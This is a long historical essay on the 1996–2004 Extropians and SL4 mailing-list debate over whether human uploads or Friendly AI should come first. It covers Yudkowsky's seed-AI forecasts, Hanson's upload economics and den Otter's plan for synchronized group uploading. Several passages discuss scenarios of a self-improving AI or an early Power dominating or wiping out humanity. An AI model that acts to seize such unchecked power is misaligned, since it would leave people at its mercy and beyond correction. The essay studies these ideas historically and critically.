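# Uploads or Friendly AI first: the debate on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, 1996–2004

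## Who took part, on which lists, and what did they mean by an upload and a Friendly AI?

Between 1996 and 2004, transhumanists on a handful of internet mailing lists argued over whether uploading or superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI) should come first. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Uploading meant copying a human mind into a computer, while the AI would be designed from scratch by engineers. Most of the debaters assumed that minds smarter than any human would one day exist, but they disagreed about whether the first should be a person or a machine. Upload-first supporters wanted superhuman AI to wait until people could upload. AI-first supporters thought that uploading was too far off to wait for, and that a designed AI had to come before it.

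### The lists and the Singularity Institute

The Extropians list started in 1991 and was the oldest forum. Its subscribers were mostly techno-optimists with libertarian politics, and many of them also read *Extropy*, the magazine of the movement around the philosopher Max More. In 2000, More introduced an approval procedure to keep out troublemakers. Yudkowsky (2000) objected in *Re: Extropians Mailing List* that barriers to entry would kill a list used mainly as a "rendezvous point for futurists".

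Eliezer Yudkowsky had by then started his own list with restricted membership. He opened it in April 1999, aged nineteen, as a smaller list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity (the arrival of minds smarter than humans) as fast as possible. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), repeats three common complaints about Extropians: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. To address these, he would approve each subscriber himself, and he said openly that the standards would follow supply and demand. The movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so a millionaire with a slight interest could get in where a poor enthusiast might not.

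The new list's charter excluded ethics, philosophy and whether a given future was desirable in principle, so members had to return to Extropians to discuss those. They also had to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential. These rules made the list a poor place to argue openly about whether AI ought to wait for uploads, and a worse one for keeping a public record of the argument. The charter wrongly gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", which was a Thursday. The covering message, sent on 5 April, gives 11 April, which was a Sunday.

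Yudkowsky also created SL4, the list where much of the later argument took place. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much future technology a person can face with "calm acceptance", in the words of the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. People tended to use the scale for whatever fascinated them, but Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. Someone at level two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". An early member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as a split from Extropians for coherent talk about the most shocking ideas. The biggest of these was artificial general intelligence, and members argued at length over whether it would be safe or dangerous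 by default.

Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which cites SL4's own index of messages by date, puts the list's first email on 6 February 2000. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* says the list began "around 2001", but a surviving message shows that this is too late. In *Re: washington post article*, Greg A (2000) replied on 2 April 2000 to a post that another member had sent to the SL4 address on 12 March.

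SL4's chat page mentions "considerable overlap" between the people in its chat room and those in the Extropy Institute's, which ran on the same machine, so SL4 was never strictly a rival camp to Extropians. The lists differed in moderation. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which invited Extropians to the list's first chat, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. The two archives are therefore uneven samples of opinion, because objectors could speak more freely on Extropians and SL4's founder was a principal party to the dispute.

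In July 2000, between the opening of SL4 and that first chat, Yudkowsky's side gained an organization when he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he wrote, had proposed an institution for reaching the Singularity. After the founding, he added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete, that starting an AI industry might prove unnecessary, and that the Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source.

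### What survives of the record

Whatever subscribers to the Extropians list said about uploads and AI from 1991 to 1995 is lost or sits in private mailboxes. In June 1999 Yudkowsky thought the list dated from 1996. Harvey Newstrom, an older subscriber, explained that it had once been for paying members only, that its rules forbade copying posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Nextropians* (1999), angrily compares the loss of five years of posts to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

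The record from 1996 onwards contains roughly 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors. Volunteers have put several copies online, and the copies differ. One copy of Yudkowsky's announcement of the Singularitarian list opens with 'The list "" has been created', because the archiving software removed the address. The same copy breaks off a sentence about the list's purposes at "sharing news of", where a second copy has "sharing news of interest". That missing word is harmless, but a line dropped from the middle of an argument can make a writer appear to hold the opposite view. Dates can also mislead. The index to one folder of 1,633 messages in the *Extropians* archive gives a range from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders had set their computer clocks wrongly. There also appears to be a gap of about a year and a half between the main Extropians archive and that of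 its successor, extropy-chat.

SL4's archive is more complete but awkward to read in bulk. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) offered to pay for a single-file version. A volunteer combined the separate web pages into a 128-megabyte file, which crashed his browser.

### The participants

Yudkowsky (born in 1979, according to the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*) was the chief advocate of AI first. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen. He took part in the debate throughout, though his emphasis moved from building a self-improving AI quickly to making sure it would be benevolent.

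His most persistent early opponent wrote as den Otter and ran a list called transtopia, on practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive it. He wanted like-minded people to watch the relevant technologies closely and to acquire wealth "by any effective means", a phrase from an earlier message of his quoted in *Singularity mailing list* (den Otter, 1998). The money would pay for a research facility devoted to superintelligence. His goal was survival, including his own, which led him to propose synchronized uploading, in which a whole group would upload at once so that no member gained power over the rest.

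Eugen Leitl also wanted AI delayed until there were uploads, but he argued on behalf of humanity as a whole. He used the term "vulnerability window" for the period in which runaway AI could wipe out biological humans, and he saw uploading as a way to end it.

The software engineer Samantha Atkins, the physician Rafal Smigrodzki and the programmer Hal Finney joined the exchanges for shorter stretches. Finney, known for his work on encryption software, had been discussing uploads with other Extropians since at least 1994, when the economist Robin Hanson thanked him for comments on a draft about uploads.

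### The terms

In these debates, an upload is a human mind that runs on a computer by emulating that person's brain. The word also refers to the act of making one. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, gave the clearest account of how uploading might work. Scientists would first learn to model small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells, for example) well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They would then take a particular brain apart, record the type, state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. If each unit's model was good enough, the whole model would respond to inputs as the original person would.

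Hanson compared uploading to porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding what the program does. Likewise, an uploader needs to understand the brain only at the lowest level, whereas an AI designer has to write a mind and so has to know how one works. Hanson argued that the copy would act as though it had feelings, and that many people would therefore believe it did, but he did not claim to show that it would have them. He also acknowledged that the process might destroy the original brain.

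He gives the example of a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall that could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than a biological one. It would draw about 16 watts and glow in air "like Tinkerbell". The example assumes that emulating a brain at normal speed takes 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory, and that engineers can build computers out of molecular machinery.

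Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising the intelligence of people who already exist, by drugs, surgery, implants or uploading. It could range from an implant that gave someone a larger working memory to a person who uploaded and then ran at 260 times normal speed. Those who wanted uploads first in effect preferred amplifying an existing mind to designing a new one, with uploading as the most powerful form of amplification.

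A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans. The closest example was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 and that could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky noted in his essay *Singularity Analysis* that EURISKO could not program itself to handle new subject areas, and he took this as a precedent for the kind of bottleneck a seed AI would have to get past. He expected no further bottlenecks between that point and a vastly superhuman mind, though he called this "just a guess". He also conceded that Max More could be right, and that self-improvement might stall, quite possibly at exactly the human level.

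Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goal system is designed to make it benevolent and keep it so as it improves itself. The term describes an AI's goals, not its manner. The Singularity Institute's main text on the subject was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which is well over two hundred pages long. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) would not qualify as Friendly. They are built to serve people and guard them from harm, and they try to do so by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomizing those who resist. Yudkowsky's own hypothetical example of a Friendly AI was the Sysop, which would control access to physical resources and prevent minds from harming one another, but otherwise leave them free.

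By the Singularity, the debaters meant the point at which minds smarter than humans come to exist and drive further change. They took the idea chiefly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer whose novels also supplied "Power", the lists' slang for a mind vastly superior to a human one. They had no settled doctrine about what such minds would be like. When Extropians discussed Vinge's version of the idea for two weeks in September 1998, Finney asked whether humans could understand posthumans at all, and Vinge himself joined in. The posts survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). The definition leaves open how such minds would arise. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999), Yudkowsky pictured the world on the day when an AI begins its ascent "or when the first intelligence-enhanced humans start to make an impact". People who agreed that a Singularity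 was coming could therefore still disagree sharply about which kind of mind should start it.

### Hanson's essay of 1994

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* appeared in *Extropy* two years before the surviving debate begins. He supposed that designing intelligence is so hard that computers reach the power of a human brain well before anyone can program them to think like one. In his scenario, neuroscientists meanwhile learn to model small brain units, which makes uploads possible. Human labour is still valuable because no human-level AI exists, so investors can profit by funding uploads who will work.

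Most of Hanson's conclusions follow from the fact that an upload can be copied. A copy needs no childhood or training, so the population of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies, if someone paid for them. In his example, an upload who is a contract lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

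To illustrate with invented figures, suppose contract lawyers earn 100 a day, and this upload would accept life on 20, plus 10 to repay the loan. She will keep agreeing to copies as long as the wage stays above 30. Each copy adds another lawyer to the market and lowers the wage, until it reaches 30. By then, colleagues who hold out for 60 have long since lost their work, and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her.

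The argument holds even if only a few uploads think as she does, so long as they cannot conspire to keep wages up and no government stops them. Hanson expected selection to favor capable people who valued life even when it was hard or short, and their values to spread as they multiplied. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since lineages that copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run to those that invested well.

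Wages would fall for ordinary humans too, while total wealth rose. Hanson concluded that almost everyone could end up better off, but his argument for this is weaker than his argument about wages. It holds for people who own varied capital, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. People with only their labour to sell would lose unless the state taxed uploads and passed on the proceeds. Hanson admitted that political systems had often failed to make such bargains.

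In the essay, Hanson asked what would follow if uploads arrived before AI, and did not argue that they should. He did urge technologists to speed up work on uploading, but he was comparing early uploads with late ones, not uploads with AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper during any delay, so the first uploads could copy themselves more widely and run faster from the start. A late transition would therefore be more sudden and more unequal than an early one, with billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads perhaps filling almost every job. He did not ask AI researchers to wait, and he noted that his financial advice (save, and hold assets other than one's own labour) would be the same if AI came first.

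The whole scenario depends on the assumption that copying a mind will be easier than designing one. Hanson said this was his impression after nine years in AI research, and that many AI researchers disagreed.

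## Why did Yudkowsky expect AI to arrive before uploading?

In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, and he promoted both AI and ways of enhancing human intelligence. By July 1999 he expected uploading to arrive twenty years after AI. He also thought that weapons made with nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity before anyone could upload. His case for AI first depended mostly on these two judgements about timing.

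### From the 1996 essay to a plan for AI

Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading that human history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life, and a few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the Extropians on 18 November 1996 in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. His summary gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

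In the best-known argument of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what would happen to the two-year doubling time of computing speeds once "computer-based AIs are doing the research". If AIs as capable as human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds four. This holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought, the researchers never have to wait for experiments or new factories, and physics sets no limit on speed.

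The same calculation applies to uploads. An upload who designed computer chips would also think twice as fast on a computer that was twice as fast. The argument explains why Yudkowsky expected rapid change once minds ran on computers, but it gives no reason to expect AI before uploading.

On the same day, he announced a second page, "Algernon's Law", a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology. The law is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawback, natural selection would probably have made it already. This is a reason to doubt that drugs or surgery offer easy gains, but it doesn't apply to uploading, because evolution could not have run a brain on faster hardware. Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) told someone who had praised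 nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that intelligence enhancement was "far more powerful" than the material wealth expected from nanotechnology.

By 1998 Yudkowsky had written a long design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", and he drew on it for *Singularity Analysis*. He then wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, which he opened to the public on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), giving 2010 as the target date. He was still revising the plan in April 2001, the date of version 1.0.10.

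In that version Yudkowsky called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity, and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. By nanotechnology he meant the machines that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had proposed, which would build things molecule by molecule, including weapons and copies of themselves. He expected powerful organizations to rush to develop the military uses and then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought nanoweapons would lack the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. The plan's deadline depended on this scenario, but he admitted that he found it hard to picture how the collapse would unfold, and that he knew of no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would take.

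The target of 2010 was the date by which Yudkowsky thought AI had to exist to arrive before nanotechnology, not his estimate of when it probably would. He would have preferred 2005. He wrote that with so little time, nobody could "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity they got.

The plan also describes how people could speed AI up. Volunteers would build an open-source AI architecture, which would first be used commercially to help programmers write and debug software. Yudkowsky thought source code was the natural domain of AI because humans have no part of the brain devoted to it. Cheaper software would attract companies, whose money and programmers would improve the architecture until a dedicated team could build a seed AI and run it on a rented supercomputer. He estimated that about $100,000 would get the work started and $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years,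 paying for two programmers, including himself. He wanted an industry because he did not expect two programmers to finish the job.

### The dates of July 1999

On 23 July 1999, in reply to den Otter's proposal that a group should upload together, Yudkowsky gave four dates.

| Development | Yudkowsky's date (CRNS) |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology becomes possible | 2015 |
| Transhuman AI becomes possible | 2020 |
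| Uploading becomes possible | 2040 |
| Uploading becomes available to the average person | 2060 |

CRNS stands for "Current Rate No Singularity". In the plan, Yudkowsky defined a CRNS date as when a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace, with no special effort to speed it up. Each date also assumes that none of the other technologies on his list has arrived yet, so the date for uploading assumes no nanotechnology to help scan brains, and the date for AI assumes no computers built by nanotechnology.

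Yudkowsky kept the same dates for AI and uploading in the plan but moved nanotechnology earlier. *Wired* reported in 1995 that Drexler expected nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky estimated a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2012. After a run of reported breakthroughs and large investments, he thought the 50% date might be 2010 or earlier.

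Each date in the table leaves out the effects of the other technologies, so the table is not a forecast of the order of events. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015 and humanity survived it, scanning a brain might become much easier, and uploading could come well before 2040. Yudkowsky used the dates to judge which technologies could arrive before nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came in 2010, AI would have to come ten years early to precede it, and uploading thirty years early. He thought this was possible for AI, which was relatively easy to invest in and accelerate, but "basically impossible" for uploading.

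He also considered what to do if nanotechnology arrived first. One proposal was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, to run on the extremely fast computers he expected to be among nanotechnology's first products. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky believed that it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and concluded that it was about a billionth as smart. As a fallback, engineers could attach tiny devices to a living person's neurons to increase the brain's power. That would require machines able to work inside the body, and he expected those to come well after nanotechnological weapons.

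He thus expected AI to come before enhanced humans, even with nanotechnology's help. But the argument about machines inside the body applies only to living brains. Scientists using Hanson's method could take the brain apart to upload someone, and Yudkowsky himself expected a rough, destructive scan to be possible before a perfect, harmless one.

In the plan and his messages to den Otter, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for expecting AI before uploading. Uploading needs far more neuroscience and computing power, anyone with that much computing power could already build an AI, and a faithful upload needs a smarter-than-human mind to supervise it.

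### How much more does uploading need?

Yudkowsky said little about the neuroscience. In the plan he described uploading technologies as "considerably harder to accelerate", and he acknowledged that he was not explaining where his dates came from. His budget suggests one reason, which is that two programmers with ordinary computers could at least begin work on an AI, while uploading required instruments that nobody had invented.

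Hanson compared uploading to porting software, since an uploader can copy a mind without knowing how it works. But the uploader still needs accurate models of brain units and a machine that can scan a whole brain, and an AI designer needs neither. Leitl, who wanted uploads to come first, agreed that they were harder than AI.

In the September 1998 discussion that Finney and colleagues preserved, Vinge remarked that uploading "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments". People who doubt that anyone can write a mind from scratch may still accept that an exact working copy of a brain would think. Vinge added that the simplest kind of upload would be only weakly superhuman, because it would think faster but no better. On this view, uploading was more likely to work eventually, but AI might arrive sooner if it worked at all.

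The claim about computing power is harder to assess. In his essay *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware as powerful as a human brain existed. If he was right, both technologies need brain-scale computers. An upload needs more only because it must also reproduce the biological details that carry the computation, which a designed mind could do without. How much more depends on how finely those details must be reproduced, which was unknown in 1999.

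Later hardware suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle to uploading. In a 1994 example, Hanson assumed that running a brain at normal speed would take 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second. A single high-end AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about that many simple arithmetic operations per second, yet nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's figure may be too low, and his instructions are not equivalent to the chip's operations. Even so, faster computers would not make up for a shortage of scans and accurate models. Yudkowsky was probably right that uploading was harder than AI, but more because of the neuroscience than the computing power, and he barely discussed the neuroscience.

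### Can computing power replace a design?

On 28 July 1999, Yudkowsky argued that AI would overtake any attempt to upload people in secret. Den Otter had suggested testing the procedure on animals and then on humans before uploading perhaps 6,000 people together. Yudkowsky replied that by the time one supercomputer could run even the tests, he would have far more computing power through distributed.net, a project that pooled the spare time of volunteers' computers. He joked that even spreadsheets would "Transcend" on hardware like that. He also argued that Leitl's genetic algorithm (a program that breeds solutions by random variation and selection) would become superintelligent, and that Lenat could simply run his AI program EURISKO again.

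The argument assumes that a large enough computer can make up for not knowing how to design a mind. Yudkowsky said nearly the opposite in the plan he made public five months later, where he wrote that a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of brilliant programming, not "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and more genius than any single breakthrough in history. The two positions are compatible if design matters on ordinary computers and brute force is enough on enormous ones. But when he proposed the brute-force seed AI, he did not claim to know that it would succeed. He thought humanity's evolutionary history made the attempt "worth a shot".

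Yudkowsky's argument also depends on how much computing power an upload project would have. Suppose, with invented figures, that a genetic algorithm needs 100 candidate minds in each of 100 generations, that each candidate takes as much computing power to run as an upload, and that testing one takes a year of simulated life. The search then takes 10,000 mind-years, which is 10,000 years on a computer that can run one upload at normal speed, or about twenty months on one that can run 6,000. These figures are generous to the genetic algorithm, since natural evolution used far larger populations and far more generations. The argument therefore has some force against a project the size of den Otter's, but little against the first single upload.

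Later developments make the argument look better. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks. Their developers train them with fairly simple methods and enormous computing power, and the networks acquire abilities that nobody programmed into them. Computing power replaced much, but not all, of the detailed design that Yudkowsky had expected to need. Researchers also spent decades improving the methods, and they relied on vast collections of human writing, which played no part in his 1999 argument.

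### Does a faithful upload need a smarter mind to supervise it?

In the same message Yudkowsky claimed that high-fidelity uploading "simply isn't possible without a transhuman observer to help". He acknowledged that he could be wrong, but said his view came from looking at the technology. He said anyone who uploaded before there was a superintelligence to help would be a "suicide volunteer".

Yudkowsky described two dangers. The first was that small errors in the scan or in the models of brain units might produce someone who seemed normal but was no longer quite the same person. Human testers might miss a change that a much smarter observer might catch. The second danger came after the scan, when the upload began to enlarge its own mind. Yudkowsky thought that human minds were too messy to survive changes to their basic structure, and that someone could pass safely from human to Power only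 with a Power's help.

His argument about enlargement is more persuasive, because no human mind has ever been through anything similar, though an upload who only ran faster would not need to change the structure of her mind. Scanning is less clearly beyond human researchers, who could compare each model with the tissue it replaced and test the method on animals first, as den Otter suggested. Yudkowsky might have replied that passing such tests would not prove that the person had survived, but a smarter observer would also need some standard for deciding whether she had.

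Even if the claim is true, AI need not come first. Yudkowsky said that the superintelligence could come from either "IA or AI", so an enhanced human could supervise uploads. In the plan he dated the first adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality to 2015 CRNS, and both AI and headbands linking minds to computers to 2020. By his own estimates, enhanced people could have been available to supervise uploads no later than AI was. A rough early upload might even have supervised later ones.

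Yudkowsky had a partial answer to this. He had promoted intelligence enhancement since "Algernon's Law", and he pointed out to den Otter that, on the available evidence, people like him tended to devote their lives to AI. Enhanced humans might do the same and build an AI before they perfected uploading. But this was a guess about what such people would want, based largely on his own case.

### Finney's doubt about AI

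The comparison with uploading also depended on AI arriving reasonably soon. On 9 June 2002, during an argument between Yudkowsky and Leitl, Finney objected that both men took this for granted when there was "little evidence that AI is on a successful path". He cited Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand, as a massive failure. Finney knew that Yudkowsky believed he had a blueprint for AI, possibly within a few years, but as far as Finney knew, no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed it. He thought AI would probably become a threat one day, but suspected that nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might pose severe problems long before then.

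Others had expressed similar doubts during the 1998 discussion. Hanson thought that the history of AI pointed to many small insights, each of which might take years of reading and experience, whereas Yudkowsky's analysis relied on a few big ones. Vinge, who had popularized the idea of the Singularity, ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood. He put an extremely rapid Singularity arising from many small connected computers first, and no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

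In the plan, Yudkowsky had already dismissed AI's record of failure. He argued that most AI programs had captured only one facet of thought and that EURISKO was the only real attempt at a mind, so AI had "no long history of failure to contend with". But this left him with a single precedent, whose source code was not available to other programmers. Its creator, Lenat, then spent years on Cyc. His decision to start entering common sense by hand is hard to explain if EURISKO had been close to a self-improving mind.

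Finney had the stronger argument in 2002, since Yudkowsky had neither a working system nor the support of specialists. But Finney's objection weakens Yudkowsky's date for AI more than his claim that AI would come before uploads. For the order to be reversed, AI would have to arrive after the first uploads, and Finney gave no date for those. AI later advanced when engineers trained neural networks on data instead of writing knowledge in by hand, so Cyc's failure was a poor guide to the prospects of the whole field.

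### From computing power to brain-inspired AI

The 1999 argument that AI would overtake uploading relied on computing power, but a later version relied on knowledge of the brain. To emulate a brain, scientists must first learn how its parts process information. Long before they can copy a whole person, they may know enough for engineers to build an AI that uses some of the same methods. Such an AI, often called neuromorphic, would have no human upbringing and might lack human emotions. People who funded upload research to avoid an alien AI could therefore end up funding the development of one.

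It is uncertain who first stated this version. Yudkowsky's messages of 23 and 28 July 1999 do not contain it, since his claim there is about computers. He came closest in the plan, where he suggested that the talent needed for AI was more likely to be found in cognitive science than in academic AI. He praised the work of David Marr, who had studied vision in brains and machines together. By the early 2010s, the full argument was familiar around the Singularity Institute. Even people there who would have preferred uploads to come first gave it as a reason to doubt that this was possible.

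The newer version avoids the older one's main weakness, because engineers would not have to find a mind by blind search. But if Hanson was right that an uploader needs to understand the brain only at the lowest level, work on uploading might not reveal how the brain thinks. Even so, a partly working emulation would be ideal for experiments, because researchers could pause it, remove pieces and run it again to find out which parts mattered.

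Whether AI would arrive first depends largely on which part of uploading technology comes last. If researchers had fast computers and good models of brain units but no way to scan a whole brain, AI designers might have years to exploit the models before anyone could upload. If researchers lacked only the computers, the first uploads might follow almost as soon as the hardware was ready. Research on uploading therefore carries a real danger of producing AI first, but that outcome is not certain.

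AI loosely based on the brain did come before uploads. Artificial neural networks go back to the 1940s, when researchers proposed simple mathematical models of nerve cells. But the idea came from basic neuroscience, decades before the debate on the lists, so the success of neural networks does not show that a project to emulate brains would have produced AI as a by-product.

### How the AI and nanotechnology forecasts turned out

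Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was his least accurate. The date in his table was 2015, and the range to which he gave a 95% chance ended in 2020. As of October 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose machine like the one Drexler described, which could make almost anything from molecules, including copies of itself. Engineers do work at the nanometre scale, for example when making computer chips, but this is not the technology Yudkowsky feared.

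Transhuman AI did not arrive by 2020 either. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Three years after Yudkowsky's date, one of the best systems in the world could not reliably complete a task of a few minutes. Progress since then has been fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

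A seed AI would also have to improve its own design, and by 2026 AI systems were doing part of that work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said that it had a system able to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. The AI that Yudkowsky forecast is at least six years late, though developers are now working on it directly.

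The forecast was more optimistic than those six years suggest. A CRNS date assumes that work continues at its existing pace, and spending on AI has grown enormously since 1999. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion that year on capital investment, much of it for AI. AI did not arrive by 2020 even with that kind of growth, so it would presumably have taken much longer at the pace of 1999.

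Yudkowsky was more accurate about how AI would first earn money. He expected the early market to be in tools for programmers, and coding has become one of the main uses of AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. But the money came from large private companies, not from the open-source movement in the original plan.

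Yudkowsky's date for uploading is still fourteen years away, but AI is already far ahead of uploading, as he predicted. He was wrong about the deadline he gave as the main reason for hurrying. The nanotechnological war that was supposed to make waiting impossible has not come, and the technology for fighting it does not exist.

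## Could a group of people be uploaded at the same moment, as den Otter proposed?

Den Otter wanted a group to upload together because he thought that whoever became superintelligent first would have power over everyone else. In November 1998, he argued that technology would eventually give one person the power of a whole nation. He warned that if someone like Hitler uploaded and expanded before anyone else, he could kill or enslave the rest of humanity without consequences. By March 1999, den Otter applied the same reasoning to every Power, whether it started as a program or as a person. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted, he wrote that no human could predict what a Power would do, and that everyone else would be "100% at its mercy".

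Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, objected that if nobody could tolerate anyone else becoming a Power before him, nobody would ever upload, since someone had to be first. Lorrey suggested choosing the first uploads for their character, testing them with lie detectors and having them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter, who trusted nobody, replied that the most dangerous candidates would beat the tests or bribe the investigators, and that even a kind person might turn into a murderous Power. He proposed instead that a small group pool its money and brainpower and transcend at the same moment, so that no member had to trust another with a head start, though he had no idea what would happen after that.

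### The plan of 1999

On 22 July 1999 den Otter proposed that researchers concentrate on uploading and, once it worked, upload everyone involved in the project at the same time. Paul Hughes, posting as paul@i2.to (1999), quoted the proposal with enthusiasm in *IA vs. AI was* and said he had been promoting IA over AI all along.

Den Otter described the steps over the next ten days. Once tests had succeeded on increasingly complex animals and then on people, the whole group would upload at once. Yudkowsky had assumed there would be six places, but den Otter answered that there could be 600 or 6,000. The uploads would then have to make themselves more intelligent, and den Otter suggested that each experiment on copies of itself. An upload would run the copies much more slowly than itself, try different settings on them, and then delete them or merge with them. If a change worked, the upload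 would adopt it and begin another round.

The human tests are a weak point in this sequence. A test subject would be the first human upload, and so would hold the position that den Otter wanted to deny to everyone. Presumably for this reason, he preferred subjects who did not "grasp the full potential of being uploaded". When Yudkowsky asked whether he planned to grab derelicts off the street, den Otter said that keen gamers would queue up to enter the ultimate game. But a volunteer who knew only about the game would not have consented to the real experiment. An upload who ran much faster than the researchers would also have plenty of time to work out what they had not told her.

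Den Otter also disputed Yudkowsky's estimate that AI would have to wait 40 years, from 2020, when Yudkowsky expected AI, to 2060, when he thought the average person could upload. Den Otter answered that the Singularity would come immediately after the first wave of uploads in 2040, so the delay would be 20 years. By the same reasoning, the world had to avoid a nanotechnological war for 25 years rather than 45, which he thought was very hard but feasible. His view that only the first wave counted was one reason he advised people to get rich.

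Den Otter was right that his plan did not depend on the average person, but he assumed that a whole group could upload in 2040. Yudkowsky explained on 1 August that he had taken the date from a paper by Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, and that it was for uploading one person at the cost of a Manhattan Project. Yudkowsky believed that the date also assumed a scan that destroyed the brain. Den Otter had rejected such scans as useless to the individual, because they would produce a copy and leave the original dead. He needed a harmless method that was cheap enough for hundreds of people, which Yudkowsky's dates put closer to 2060. The delay would therefore have been more than 20 years, and longer for a larger group.

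### The "Uploads and betrayal" thread

The argument resumed on Extropians in late November 1999 under the title "Uploads and betrayal". An opponent told Yudkowsky that by switching on an AI he alone would pass judgement on the world. He replied that the superintelligence would do the judging. The same charge applied to den Otter's group, which would also have settled everyone's future without asking them.

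Yudkowsky then offered to run the whole group through the uploading machinery, if they ever got as far as building it, start them all at the same moment and walk away. Alternatively, they could upload him without upgrading him, and he would act as a judge to make sure the others advanced together. If they did not trust him, he could write an AI to do the job. Den Otter answered on 1 December that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in a program's source code, so the group would still have to trust him. But den Otter thought Yudkowsky more trustworthy than most people, and said he was willing to help write a specialized AI for uploading.

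The offer exposed a gap in the plan. Somebody or something has to operate the machinery while the members are being uploaded, and that operator gets the head start the plan was supposed to prevent.

In the same message den Otter suggested that there might never be a single moment of uploading, because people might gradually add hardware to their brains and bodies until the biological parts were redundant. Billy Brown had recommended something similar in a July message that den Otter answered. Brown thought that uploading was much harder than its supporters realized, and that brain implants would deliver benefits long before it was possible. Gradual replacement would have removed much of the danger of the scan, and it suited den Otter's wish to remain the same continuous person. But it would also have made it harder for a group to upload at the same moment, since people would get implants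 of different quality at different times. There would be no first wave for den Otter to join if, as Brown expected, a significant fraction of the population was already running mostly in software by the time complete uploads were possible.

He also said that a viable colony away from Earth had to exist before practical nanotechnological weapons did. In March he had wanted a refuge on Mars, where research on uploading could continue. Yudkowsky had replied that the most anyone could hope for was a space habitat that used nanotechnology to support itself. If Yudkowsky was right, a refuge from nanotechnological weapons would itself need nanotechnology.

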